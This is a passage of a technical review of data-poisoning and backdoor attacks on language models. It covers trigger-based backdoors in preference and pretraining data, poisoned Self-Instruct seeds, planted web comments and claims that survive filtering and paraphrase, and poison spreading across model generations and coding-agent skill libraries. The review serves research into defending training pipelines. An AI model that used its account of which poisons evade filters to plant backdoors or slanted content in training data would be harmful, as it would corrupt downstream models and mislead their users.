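After instruction tuning, developers often train a model on preferences. Each example contains a request and two answers, one marked as better, and the model learns to favour answers like the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. An attacker can plant a brand name in this data too, by making the preferred answer mention it.

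Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, tested this on 22 models. They had GPT-4o-mini revise preferred answers so that they mentioned one of four targets: Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. They also added a short trigger sentence to the end of each poisoned request. The poisoned pairs made up 3% of a public dataset. The score was the difference

$$\mathrm{AS} = f_{\text{trigger}} - f_{\text{clean}}$$

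where $f_{\text{trigger}}$ is the share of the poisoned model's answers that mention the target when the trigger is present, and $f_{\text{clean}}$ is the same share for a model trained on clean data. Subtracting the second term removes the mentions that would have occurred anyway, which the re-test of AutoPoison did not do.

In PoisonBench, scores averaged over the four targets ranged from 0.67 points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.90 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Llama-2-7B was nearly immune when the target was Tesla, scoring 4.3, but highly vulnerable when it was Trump, scoring 95.9. Its average of 66.87 was among the highest, although it had resisted AutoPoison best at low poisoning ratios. The wording of the trigger mattered just as much. With Tesla as the target, Llama-3-8B's scores ranged from 5.1 to 96.6 across eight triggers. A result for one target and one trigger is therefore weak evidence of how vulnerable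 a model is in general.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poison ratio from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve to the results. For Tesla and Qwen-1.5-14B it was

$$\log f = 153.99\,r - 7.36$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that mention Tesla and $r$ is the poison ratio. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. The equation hardly supports that. If the logarithm is the natural one, each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about 4.7, but the first 0.1% multiplies them by only 1.17. The effect starts small and accelerates. It cannot accelerate for long, either, since the fitted line reaches 100% of answers at a ratio of 4.8%. The equation is best read as a description of the range between these extremes.

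A more recent experiment suggests that a model can learn a poisoned preference without fully acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapted PoisonBench's training procedure, using 10% poisoned pairs that favoured negative remarks about AI whenever the subject came up. The trained models expressed the negative view more often on new prompts. But ranking two finished answers is easier than writing one of the favoured kind, and the models expressed the view less reliably than their preference for the poisoned answers would suggest.

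### Model size

The claim that larger models are easier to poison has not held up as a general rule. In PoisonBench, it fits the Qwen-2.5 family only roughly. The average score rose from 7.95 at 0.5 billion parameters to 78.27 at 14 billion, with a drop at 3 billion, then fell to 54.03 at 32 billion. In the Llama-2 family, the 7-billion-parameter model was over five times as vulnerable as the 13-billion one. Sun and colleagues tested 864 combinations of model, task and type of poison and found that size was the weakest of the six factors they measured. After they controlled for the other factors, its correlation with success was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The task and the length of the answers mattered far more, and short answers were easier to poison than long ones.

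Li and colleagues likewise found no clear trend with model size in their re-test, but their evidence against one is weak. Their largest model is a Qwen model and the other two are Llama models, so its result may reflect other differences between the families as well as size. Of the two Llama models, the larger mentioned McDonald's more often, in 37 of 500 answers compared with 20, which agrees with the 2023 result. The differences in refusal rates are small enough to be due to chance.

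The effect of model size is also complicated by the fact that developers train larger models on more data. A larger model may learn faster from each poisoned example, but it also trains on many more clean ones. Those clean examples protect it only if an attack's strength depends on the share of poisoned examples in the data rather than their number.

### The share and the number of poisoned examples

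Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on this question in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They poisoned each corpus with 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish.

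A hundred poisoned documents were not enough for the attack to work, but 250 worked to a similar degree on every size of model. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If the attack's strength depended on this share, it should have been far weaker on the largest model.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the stage that AutoPoison targets. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack succeeded about equally often whether the dataset contained 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. They got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

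All of these attacks used a trigger, but AutoPoison does not, and that difference may well reverse the conclusion. Draganov and colleagues planted a fondness for Catholicism in a model without using a trigger. They found that 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones had the same effect as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. Both datasets were 40% poisoned, so in this case the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number.

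Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) help to explain the disagreement in *Homeopathic Learning*, where they found that clean data can even strengthen a triggered attack. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asks for the name of a bird and receives one that went out of use in the 19th century. Models trained on such names sometimes start to answer all kinds of questions as if it were still that century. With the poisoned examples alone, 8.1% of the answers to Michael were like this. When they added 20,000 examples in which other users received modern bird names, the figure rose to 71.9%, while answers to other users stayed normal.

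Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave the cause of the behaviour unclear. Suppose that a model's tendency to show the behaviour is the sum of a part $w_{\text{task}}$, which comes from the kind of request, and a part $w_{\text{trigger}}$, which applies only when the trigger is present. The poisoned examples contain both, so they require only that

$$w_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{trigger}} = 1$$

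A model can meet this condition by linking the old-fashioned style to questions about birds and ignoring the name Michael. It will then behave normally when Michael asks about something else. The clean examples pair the same kind of request, without the trigger, with normal behaviour. They add the condition $w_{\text{task}} = 0$, so the whole effect must come from the trigger. The two conditions do not conflict, so a model can satisfy both however many clean examples there are.

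Without a trigger, they do conflict. The $n_p$ poisoned examples then call for $w_{\text{task}} = 1$ and the $n_c$ clean ones for $w_{\text{task}} = 0$, on requests of the same kind. The value that minimises the total squared error is

$$w_{\text{task}} = \frac{n_p}{n_p + n_c}$$

which is the poison ratio. Every clean answer that does not mention McDonald's is evidence against mentioning it, and adding more of them weakens the attack. This is a very crude model of a language model, and the re-test shows its limits, since a 10% ratio produced injection rates below 10% and refusal rates well above it. But it does account for the difference between the results of Souly and colleagues and those of Draganov and colleagues, and it suggests that AutoPoison belongs with the latter. Nobody has yet tested this directly by keeping the number of AutoPoison examples fixed and adding clean data.

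In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues used 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model instructed to answer in German. A second model trained on these lists alone never answered in German, but with 100,000 clean lists added, it did so in 72.0% of its answers to Michael. The trigger was essential, since the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the name from the poisoned examples. However, clean data could not make up for too few poisoned examples. A model trained on 100 of the old bird names instead of 600 showed the 19th-century manner in only 7.7% of answers, even though the dataset was just as large.

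The contrast also helps to interpret the fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues. For every harmful request with the trigger, their datasets contained a harmful request without it, which the assistant refused. The model therefore always had the examples it needed to identify the trigger, however much other data there was.

PoisonForge's results seem consistent with this account, even though the attack used no trigger phrase. Sun and colleagues included only ten poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones, and the planted word appeared in an average of 38.8% of the poems that 12 models wrote. The clean examples came from 20 other tasks and included no poems. Every poem in the dataset was therefore poisoned, and the request for a poem served as a trigger. Outside the targeted task, the planted word appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers on average. The attack would presumably have been less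 effective if the dataset had included many clean poems. AutoPoison lacks this protection from clean data because it poisons instructions at random.

The models in PoisonForge also picked up target words that were not in the poisoned examples. In one version of the attack, the ten poisoned examples mentioned seven different years from a chosen set of 56. The trained models used an average of 39 years from the set, most of which had never appeared in the poisoned examples. When the targets were celebrity names, the models mostly repeated the two or three names in the examples. Searching the training data for the words a model overuses could therefore miss much of the poison.

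Even for triggered attacks, a few hundred poisoned documents have been shown to be enough only for simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues tested gibberish output, switching from English to German and obeying harmful requests, and they left open whether more complicated behaviours need more poison. They also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor, but they did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training persist through the full sequence of later training.

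*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a backdoor meant for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just producing text. When 0.1% of a 4-billion-parameter model's pre-training data was poison, the backdoor survived instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. After all three stages, it appeared in at least one of 32 attempts on 20.0% of prompts. When the poison made up 0.01% or 0.0005% of the data, it appeared on at most 1.4% of prompts. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.0005% is 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the roughly 420,000 in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. Each run used a single random seed, but the results suggest that an amount of poison large enough to make a model write gibberish can be far too small to teach it a more complex task.

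## Poisoned seed tasks and source documents in self-generated datasets

When developers generate their own data, an attacker has to plant text where the generator will read it. In Self-Instruct, the generator reads a small set of seed tasks. In many later pipelines, it reads a large collection of documents, often from the web. No published experiment appears to have poisoned Self-Instruct's own seeds, so that risk is inferred from how the method works. Researchers have studied document poisoning more, and found that a plausible claim on a web page can often survive processing that destroys cruder poison.

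### The Self-Instruct loop

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates wrote by hand, each with an instruction and one worked example. Of these, 25 were classification tasks, whose answers come from a short list of labels. The other 150 included tasks such as converting a temperature or turning down a job offer by email. The generator was the original GPT-3, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so the prompts gave it a pattern to continue.

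The 175 tasks form the initial pool, and the pipeline then repeats four steps:

1. It draws eight instructions from the pool, six human-written and two generated earlier, and puts them in a numbered list. GPT-3 continues the list with up to seven new instructions.
2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task. Its prompt contains 12 classification and 19 other instructions from the seeds, with the correct verdicts.
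3. GPT-3 writes worked examples of the new task. It normally writes the input first and then the answer. For classification it starts from the label, because the usual order gave lopsided data: for a task about detecting grammar errors, GPT-3 mostly wrote sentences without any.
4. Filters remove duplicates and malformed text, and the surviving tasks join the pool.

Wang and colleagues produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples for about $600. Training on them raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. An OpenAI model trained on private user data and human annotations scored 40.8.

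### Two routes for a bad seed

A bad seed can influence the generated tasks directly when it appears as an example in a prompt. Each task-writing prompt contains six of the 175 seeds, so each seed appears in about 3.4% of them. At seven new instructions per prompt, the dataset took at least 7,500 prompts, and each seed would have appeared in more than 250. Wang and colleagues expected the choice of seeds to matter, noting that GPT-3 is more likely to write coding tasks when the prompt contains them, and that seeds with code in their answers help it to write code.

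The task-writing prompts include only the seeds' instructions, and a slanted instruction could appear in any of them. The seeds' answers appear in the step 3 prompts, which use a fixed set of seeds as examples. A slanted answer could therefore influence many generated answers, but only if its seed is in that set.

A poisoned seed can also affect later prompts indirectly, through the pool. Suppose a seed asks why a certain product is better than its rivals, and GPT-3 responds with similar questions about other products. Those questions join the pool and can become examples in later prompts, even prompts that do not include the original seed. Only generated instructions become examples, not generated answers, so a brand name that appears only in answers, as AutoPoison's does, cannot spread this way.

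A simple calculation shows how much the loop could add. Let $s$ be the share of seeds with some unwanted content and $g$ the share of generated instructions with it. Suppose that new instructions contain it $c$ times as often as the examples in their prompts. With six seeds and two generated instructions per prompt, the share among new instructions is

$$c \cdot \frac{6s + 2g}{8}$$

The pool settles where this equals $g$, which for $c$ below 4 gives

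$$g = \frac{3cs}{4 - c}$$

If GPT-3 reproduces the content as often as it appears in the prompt ($c = 1$), then $g = s$ and the loop doesn't amplify it. If GPT-3 reproduces it twice as often ($c = 2$), the share among generated instructions is three times the share among seeds. A pipeline that used eight seeds in every prompt would have reached twice the share, so the loop raises the result by only half, because the six human-written examples limit the increase. This estimate is rough because it ignores the filters and treats $c$ as constant, and nobody seems to have measured $c$ for a poisoned seed.

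*SeDi-Instruct* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) describes a form of Self-Instruct whose prompts draw only on the seeds, which closes the indirect route. The paper's own method opens that route wider by replacing some seeds with generated instructions during training. It takes candidates from the training batches with the largest gradient norm, a measure of how strongly a batch pushes the model to change. It drops seeds when the similarity filter rejects most of the instructions they lead to. These criteria favour examples that are new to the model and seeds that produce variety. A loaded question could meet both and replace a human-written seed in the prompts.

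### What the filters check

Self-Instruct's main filter compares each new instruction with every instruction in the pool and rejects it if the similarity is 0.7 or more. The measure is ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its usual form, for texts of $m$ and $n$ words whose longest shared sequence has $\ell$ words, it is

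$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{m + n}$$

The generated instructions average about 16 words. The filter rejects one of two instructions of that length only if they share at least 12 words in the same order. This limits the effect of a bad seed that GPT-3 copies almost word for word, because the near-copies never enter the pool, but it doesn't stop differently worded questions that all favour the same product.

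The remaining filters are simpler. They drop instructions that are very long or very short, and those containing words such as "image" or "graph", which usually mean that a text model cannot do the task. They also remove repeated examples, examples that give the same input different answers, and answers that only repeat the input. No filter checks whether an answer is correct or whether it serves an attacker's purpose.

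Wang and colleagues had a co-author check 200 examples from the finished data by hand. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the answer was correct and acceptable in only 58%. They still considered the data useful because most of the faulty examples were partly correct or at least in the right format. Filters that miss so many ordinary errors have little chance of catching a fluent but slanted answer.

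Kim and colleagues report that Self-Instruct generates 24,000 instructions to keep 10,000, so it discards about 58% of them, and the proportion grows as the pool fills up. They criticize the lack of any validation beyond the similarity test. A developer who knew only the rejection rate might easily overestimate how strictly the remaining data had been checked.

### What researchers have argued and measured about seeds

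In the original Self-Instruct, the research group wrote all 175 seed tasks, so an outsider had no obvious way to add a poisoned one. Unnatural Instructions, a dataset from the same period, took its seeds from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks. A developer who takes seeds from a public collection depends on its contributors and reviewers.

Published warnings about such pipelines are mostly general. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, an attacker who compromises any stage of data generation can poison the result, and each round of a loop compounds the bias of the one before. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) treats synthetic data as a separate stage and names two risks: model collapse, in which models deteriorate after repeated training on model-written text, and the amplification of bias through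 feedback. Both can happen without an attacker. Wang and colleagues similarly feared that their own loop might amplify stereotypes. These arguments are reasonable, but none includes a measurement of what a poisoned seed does.

The nearest measurements on ordinary training data concern social bias. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate biased text. They then trained the same model on mixtures in which this text made up 5% to 50% and unbiased data made up the rest. The trained model was better at identifying men's professions from their biographies and worse at identifying women's, whatever the share or type of bias. In a test of hiring recommendations, repeating the cycle increased the effect and eventually harmed the majority group too.

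This supports the direct route, because a slant introduced through the generation prompt reached the trained model. It is weaker evidence about the Self-Instruct loop, because the researchers retrained the model in each round, so the bias could build up in its parameters. Self-Instruct keeps GPT-3 fixed and changes only its examples. Some of the bias also came from the model itself. In the hiring test, the largest disparities came from data written under a neutral prompt, with no gender cues and no attempt at balance.

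One experiment, in *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), also considered a deliberate attacker, though the target was a different kind of model, a safety classifier. Instructions hidden in seed samples could reach the classifier's training data, but a generator trained to resist such instructions ignored them. That training would not obviously help against a slanted seed task, which, like a slanted document, needs no hidden instruction.

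### Pipelines that start from documents

GPT-3 generates Self-Instruct's answers from what it learned in training, which is why so many are wrong. Pipelines that start from documents vary in how much of the document ends up in the answer.

Instruction backtranslation uses source documents most directly, because the document itself becomes the answer. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) treated 502,000 web passages as replies to unknown requests. They trained one model on 3,200 human-written instruction-answer pairs in reverse, so that it could write an instruction for each passage. Another model, trained on the same pairs in the normal direction, rated the new pairs on a five-point scale. The researchers retrained it on the best pairs and had it rate everything again, which left 41,821 pairs in the top category. A 65-billion-parameter model trained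 on these and the original pairs beat OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Here, an outsider's text goes into the dataset as the response, so it does not have to influence an oracle model. The main obstacle is the rating step. Rating clearly helps, since training on the unrated pairs brought no improvement, but the researchers say that even their later raters were not very precise. They also warn that the method could amplify biases in web text. Their model recognised biased statements more accurately than the original model (60.3% against 50.0%), but they caution that it may still write them.

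The researchers also labelled the data to improve quality, adding one fixed sentence to the human-written examples and another to those from the web. Tan and colleagues used a similar technique and found that including a line explaining an unwanted habit in training prompts made the habit rarer once the line was removed. Labelling web-derived answers might likewise make a planted slant rarer when the label is absent. The benefit would be small, though, because the model performed best with both sentences in its prompt, so the web label would usually be present. Nobody has tested the idea on poisoned data.

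*Self-QA* (Zhang and Yang, 2023) keeps the oracle model but replaces the human-written seeds with web pages, books and tables. The model reads a document, writes ten questions about it, and then answers each question with the document in its context. The prompt instructs the model to preserve the key information and never to mention that there was a source. A final filter removes answers that break this rule or do not fit the required format.

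Zhang and Yang list guaranteed correctness among their method's advantages over Self-Instruct, but their prompt only requires the output to agree with the source document. This helps when the document is accurate. In their example, their trained model gave a company's address correctly and ChatGPT got it wrong. When the document is false or slanted, the finished pair presents the error as fact, because the pair omits the source, much as AutoPoison's data omits the adversarial context. The training data then has no examples of attributing the claim to a source with words like "according to this web page".

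More recent pipelines do this on a far larger scale. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) turned about 18 million real user queries into templates with blanks. Its pipeline matches the templates to documents from pre-training corpora, fills in the blanks and picks out a passage that answers the resulting question. At least 80% of each answer is copied from the document, which the researchers prefer to generating new text. They published over a billion pairs and showed that models pre-trained only on such data gave better answers than models pre-trained on the original documents.

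A small judge model scores each FineInstructions pair from 1 to 5 for how well the answer addresses the question, and only pairs that score 4 or 5 are kept. In practice, this filter also removes answers that have no basis in the source document, so it is a sensible check on a model that makes things up. However, a planted claim passes easily because it is in the document.

### From a web comment to a training corpus

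These pipelines can use a planted text only if it reaches the collection of documents. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment left on a web page would do so. They considered public comments because anyone may be able to add one to a site that someone else owns. They made the estimate without posting anything on real sites, by replacing existing comments on archived pages with their own text and running the pages through the tools that produced Dolma 3, an open corpus. The pages came from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open training corpora.

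Their estimate is the product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page takes comments}) \times P(\text{comment extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

They detected comments on 3.4% of the pages. The software that extracts text from web pages preserved 71.9% of the substituted comments, and 5.5% of the pages then passed the filters for form, language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13% of pages, or roughly one in 750.

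Graf and colleagues point out that this is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. The comparison makes the risk sound larger than it is, because it assumes that the attacker tries every page in the crawl. The figure for pages that take comments is also generous, because in a separate count only about 23% of pages with comment systems let people post without an account. If those pages pass through the later stages at the same rate, the chance for an attacker without accounts falls to about 0.03%. The researchers acknowledge that sites may also block automated posting in ways that an archived page does not show. But their filters come from a single pipeline, and another developer's might be looser.

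Pages with planted text passed the filters 5.5% of the time, which the researchers did not consider significantly different from the 7.2% rate for the same pages with their original comments. Most of the loss therefore comes from the filters favoring certain kinds of page, whether or not they contain planted text. Advertisements also put outsiders' words on other people's sites, but they did not carry planted text into the archived pages. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots, because the content loads only when a browser runs the page's code.

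A comment that reaches a corpus still has to become part of an answer. In FineInstructions, most passages chosen as answers come from between 19% and 71% of the way through a document. Comments usually follow the main text, so the pipeline would probably skip many of them. No published experiment appears to have tested whether planted comments end up in the answers.

### Planted claims after rewriting

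Some developers have a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether four kinds of planted poison text survive this rewriting. They took pages that had already passed every filter and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Pages checked | Still present after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
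| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |
| Harmful answer with a trigger | 300 | Answer 70.0%, trigger 6.7% |
| Trigger followed by random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| Question repeated word for word after a trigger | 310 | 1.0% |

How well paraphrasing works as a defence depends heavily on what the attacker planted. The paraphrasing model preserved meaning and discarded oddities such as random characters. A harmful answer has meaning to preserve, but its trigger is a meaningless string, and the backdoor cannot activate without it. The planted claims were ordinary sentences, for example that pilots prefer Boeing's aircraft to Airbus's, and about two thirds of them survived. Graf and colleagues do not say that the claims were false, and the paraphraser had no instruction to check them.

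Graf and colleagues also tested whether such claims change a model. They pre-trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with the claims added, then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement praising the favoured company than to the same statement with the names swapped. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest model did so in 71.5% of cases, against 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction tuning on clean data removed most of this effect, especially in the larger models, and left the largest at 54.0%, against 51.3% for the clean model. But a pipeline that builds its questions and answers from the same web pages could reintroduce the claims.

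## Whether the poison passes from one model to the next

A model trained on poisoned answers may later generate training data, which could carry the planted behaviour to developers who never used the original dataset. In the main experiment on this question, ordinary poison almost disappeared from the new data because hardly any of the queries were about the planted topics. AutoPoison's behaviours are not limited to a topic, so they may not disappear in the same way. In a similar experiment, a habit of inserting advertisements passed to a second model.

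### Rounds and model generations

A pipeline such as Self-Instruct feeds its output back into its prompts, so poison can spread from round to round without any change to the generator. For the poison to pass from one model to the next, a poisoned model has to show the planted behaviour when it answers a developer's queries, and a new model has to learn that behaviour by training on the answers.

A high attack success rate does not guarantee that the behaviour will reach the new data. Researchers measure attack success with questions chosen to bring the behaviour out, such as questions about Joe Biden for a model with a planted opinion of him, but a developer generating a general-purpose dataset sends queries on all kinds of topics. The infection rate is the share of the newly generated data that contains the planted content.

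### Infection rates with ordinary poison

Liang and colleagues measured infection rates in September 2025, using Llama-3-8B. They trained the model on 4,000 or 5,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned, and then had it answer other queries from the same collections. Three of the planted behaviours had no trigger, and they planted each of these in two formats, as free-standing text and as a question with its answer. The other three needed a trigger, and they tested each with five published methods, including virtual prompt injection.

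| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Lowest infection rate | Highest infection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opinion of Donald Trump | No | 0.00% | 0.20% |
| A false value for the mathematical constant *e* | No | 0.22% | 1.10% |
| Naming OpenAI as the best technology company | No | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | 0.00% | 0.12% |
| Negative remarks | Yes | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| Refusing requests | Yes | 0.00% | 0.40% |

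The paper's text gives an infection rate below 0.1%, but 9 of the 21 results in its tables are higher. The rate for the false value of *e* reached 1.10%, eleven times the stated limit. Still, every result is below the 2% poison ratio of the original data, so the poison became rarer in every case.

Some of these low rates are only weak evidence that synthetic data resists poison. The two models meant to recommend OpenAI did so in only 0% and 5.3% of direct tests, so they had little to pass on. The models with the false value of *e* passed 84% and 100% of the attacker's direct tests, and 13 of the 15 triggered attacks succeeded at least 84% of the time. These models are stronger evidence because they had learned the planted behaviour but rarely showed it when they wrote new data.

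### Few queries touched the planted topics

Liang and colleagues attribute the low rates to developers' queries, which are rarely related to the planted topics. They searched three public datasets, with 4.3 million queries in total, for related queries. In each of four comparisons, at most 0.24% of the queries were related. On their conference poster, they describe ordinary attacks as a "peak" within a narrow range of inputs. Queries outside that range get normal answers.

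The explanation amounts to a simple product:

$$\text{infection rate} \approx P(\text{query can bring out the behaviour}) \times P(\text{model shows it} \mid \text{such a query})$$

If 0.24% of queries concern the topic and the model shows the behaviour every time, the infection rate is 0.24%. The attacker can add more poison to make the model show the behaviour more often on those queries, up to 100%, but the developer's choice of queries determines how many concern the topic. The researchers therefore argue that even a 40% poison ratio would not help the attacker. Triggers face a similar limit, since a developer's queries would contain a rare trigger string only by accident.

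The highest infection rate does not fit this explanation. In the maths collection that the researchers used for the false value of *e*, the share of related queries was 0.00%. Yet the model that had learned the false value from free-standing text included it in 1.10% of its answers, so it must have brought up the constant in answers to questions about other things. Free-standing text may be less likely to stay within a topic, although the same format hardly spread at all for Trump and OpenAI. The paper does not discuss the exception.

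The paper doesn't report how often a clean model produces the refusals and negative remarks that the triggers are meant to cause. A clean model would presumably also refuse a few requests and make a few negative remarks, so the true infection rates for these behaviors may be even lower than those in the table.

### Planted text inside unrelated answers

Liang and colleagues then designed a variant that does spread, which they call the Virus Infection Attack. It puts the planted text inside answers to unrelated questions, rather than in separate examples about its own topic. The model learns to include the text in ordinary answers, so clean queries can elicit it.

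The poison ratio was again 2%. In 24 of the 30 tests based on triggered attacks, more than half of the new answers contained planted text, and the lowest rate in the 30 tests was 22%. For the three behaviours without a trigger, the rate varied from 0.2% to 87.8%, depending on how the researchers inserted the text. Models trained on the new data showed the planted behaviour about as often as the models that had written the data.

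The change that let the poison spread also made the original attack less effective. With four of the five triggered methods, the models had made negative remarks or refused on cue in at least 95% of direct tests, but under the variant they did so in 18.5% to 64%. Teaching a model to produce the text anywhere seems to have weakened the text's link to the trigger.

The planted text in the new answers can also be crude. In the middle of a letter to an estate agent about houses with large gardens, one model wrote that people believe Donald Trump is a bad person. Another stated that *e* is 3.14 and added in the same sentence that this is really the value of pi. The infection rate counts both answers because it records only whether the planted text is present. But a reader or a model might learn little from a claim corrected in the same answer, and a perplexity filter can look for sentences that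 fit their surroundings this badly.

The researchers trained a chain of five model generations, the first on the original poisoned data and each later one on data written by the model before it. With ordinary poison, the attack success rate fell sharply after the first generation, while with the variant it stayed stable and even rose. This matches the infection rates, since a model can learn very little of the attack from training data that contains almost no planted text.

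In a summary for general readers in *VIA*, Liang (2026) warns that poison in an open base model could reach every model trained on its answers (distilled from it). The experiments do not support so broad a claim, because they used one base model, some versions of the variant hardly spread, and nobody filtered the data between generations. They do show that the protection found against ordinary poison depends on the attacker keeping to a narrow topic or trigger.

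### Behaviours that suit any instruction

A model poisoned with AutoPoison can mention McDonald's or decline to help in response to almost any instruction, so the first probability in the product is close to 1. The infection rate then depends almost entirely on how well the model has learned the behaviour.

The 2026 re-test of AutoPoison by Li, Liu and colleagues gives an idea of the likely rates, although it had a different purpose. Its models answered ordinary Alpaca instructions, as they would if a developer were using them to write a dataset. At a 10% poison ratio, they mentioned McDonald's in at most 7.4% of answers and refused about a quarter of requests. A developer who stored those answers would have a new poisoned dataset, even without choosing any queries to suit the attacker.

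Liang and colleagues used a fifth as much poison, so these rates can be compared with theirs only roughly, by dividing each rate by its poison ratio. The share of answers that mentioned McDonald's was 0.40 to 0.74 times the share of poisoned training examples. The ratio was 0.55 for the false value of *e* in free-standing text and at most 0.23 for the other 20 results with ordinary poison. The McDonald's habit therefore shrank too, but usually by less.

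The refusals rose to between 2.4 and 2.7 times the poison ratio. If a later generation repeated that increase, over-refusal would grow quickly and the advertising would slowly decline. However, the poison may not have caused all of the refusals, and a developer would probably notice that refusals made up a quarter of the answers and discard the refusals. There is also no evidence that a model trained on the new answers would respond to them as the previous model responded to AutoPoison's.

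No published experiment appears to have tested whether the effects of AutoPoison itself pass from one model to the next. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists it with virtual prompt injection among attacks on instruction tuning, and describes how both affect the model trained on the poisoned data.

### Advertisements passed from teacher to student

Chaudhari and colleagues came closest to such a test, with a single step from one model to another. They trained a teacher, Gemma2-9B, on about 10,000 examples, 50 of which advertised Gibble, a company they had invented. The teacher then answered 5,000 queries from ten tasks, and a smaller student, Gemma2-2B, trained on its answers. When one test question asked for two numbers on a list that add up to 53, both models gave the right pair and then recommended Gibble's spreadsheet software.

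| Share of answers with an advertisement | The student's ten training tasks | Tasks new to both models |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 69.2% | 5.6% |
| Student | 73.6% | 33.4% |

No clean model produced any of these advertisements. The habit therefore passed to the student, and no trigger phrase was involved.

Much of this success comes from the choice of poisoned queries. The attacker in this experiment can sample queries from the ten tasks on which the student will train, whereas Liang and colleagues assume an attacker with no control over the developer's queries. The teacher's clean examples came from 20 other tasks, so every example from the ten tasks in its training data contained an advertisement, and the kind of task could serve as a trigger, much as the request for a poem did in PoisonForge. On tasks new to both models, only 5.6% of the teacher's answers contained an advertisement. That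 figure better indicates what would happen if the developer's queries had little in common with the attacker's.

The paper emphasises that the student amplifies the bias, by a factor of six on the new tasks. But only 0.5% of the teacher's training examples contained an advertisement, compared with roughly 69% of the student's. With advertisements in most of its training data, across all ten of its tasks, the student could be expected to advertise more widely than its teacher.

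The smaller increase on the student's own tasks is harder to explain away, because it recurred with each pair of models and each planted behaviour. For example, the rate of suggesting meat dishes in summaries of recipe reviews rose from 46.8% in the teacher to 72.4% in the student. Greedy decoding may contribute, since it can turn a slight preference into a constant habit. But it cannot be the only cause, because the student also advertised more than the teacher when the models picked tokens with some randomness.

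The transfer worked even between unrelated models, from Google's Gemma models to Alibaba's Qwen models and in the other direction. The student's earlier training mattered more than whether the models were related. On new tasks, a student that had already been through instruction tuning advertised in 36.6% of its answers, compared with 50.6% for one that had only been pre-trained. A company that trains a new assistant from its own base model may therefore be more exposed than one that adjusts a finished assistant.

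### A branching process in a library of programs

Whether a behaviour fades or grows over many steps depends on how much of it each step passes on. Epidemiologists describe the early spread of a disease with a branching process, in which each case causes some average number of new cases. In *EVOMAL*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to coding agents that reuse programs they wrote earlier.

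For each task, such an agent writes a small program, called a skill, and saves it in a library. For a later task, a search tool retrieves the five skills that match it best, and the agent imitates them as it writes a new one. If one of the five contains malicious code, the agent may copy that code into the new skill. The model's parameters never change, so the code spreads between rounds of a single pipeline rather than from one model to another.

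Let $\rho$ be the average number of infected skills in the next round that descend from one infected skill in this round. Wu and colleagues write it as a product of three factors:

$$\rho = c \cdot q \cdot \phi$$

Here $q$ is the average number of times per round that the search tool retrieves the skill, $c$ is the probability that the agent copies the malicious code from a retrieved skill, and $\phi$ is the fraction of new skills that enter the next round's library. Starting from $Z_0$ infected skills, the expected number after $t$ rounds is

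$$E[Z_t] = Z_0\,\rho^t$$

The poison eventually dies out if each item leaves fewer than one copy on average, and it can survive if each leaves more than one. With an average of 0.8 copies, about a third of the original number remains after five steps ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). With an average of 1.2, there are about 2.5 times as many on average ($1.2^5 \approx 2.5$), but the poison can still die out because an item may by chance leave no copies. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, with an average of 1.2, the line that starts from a single item dies out about 69% of the time.

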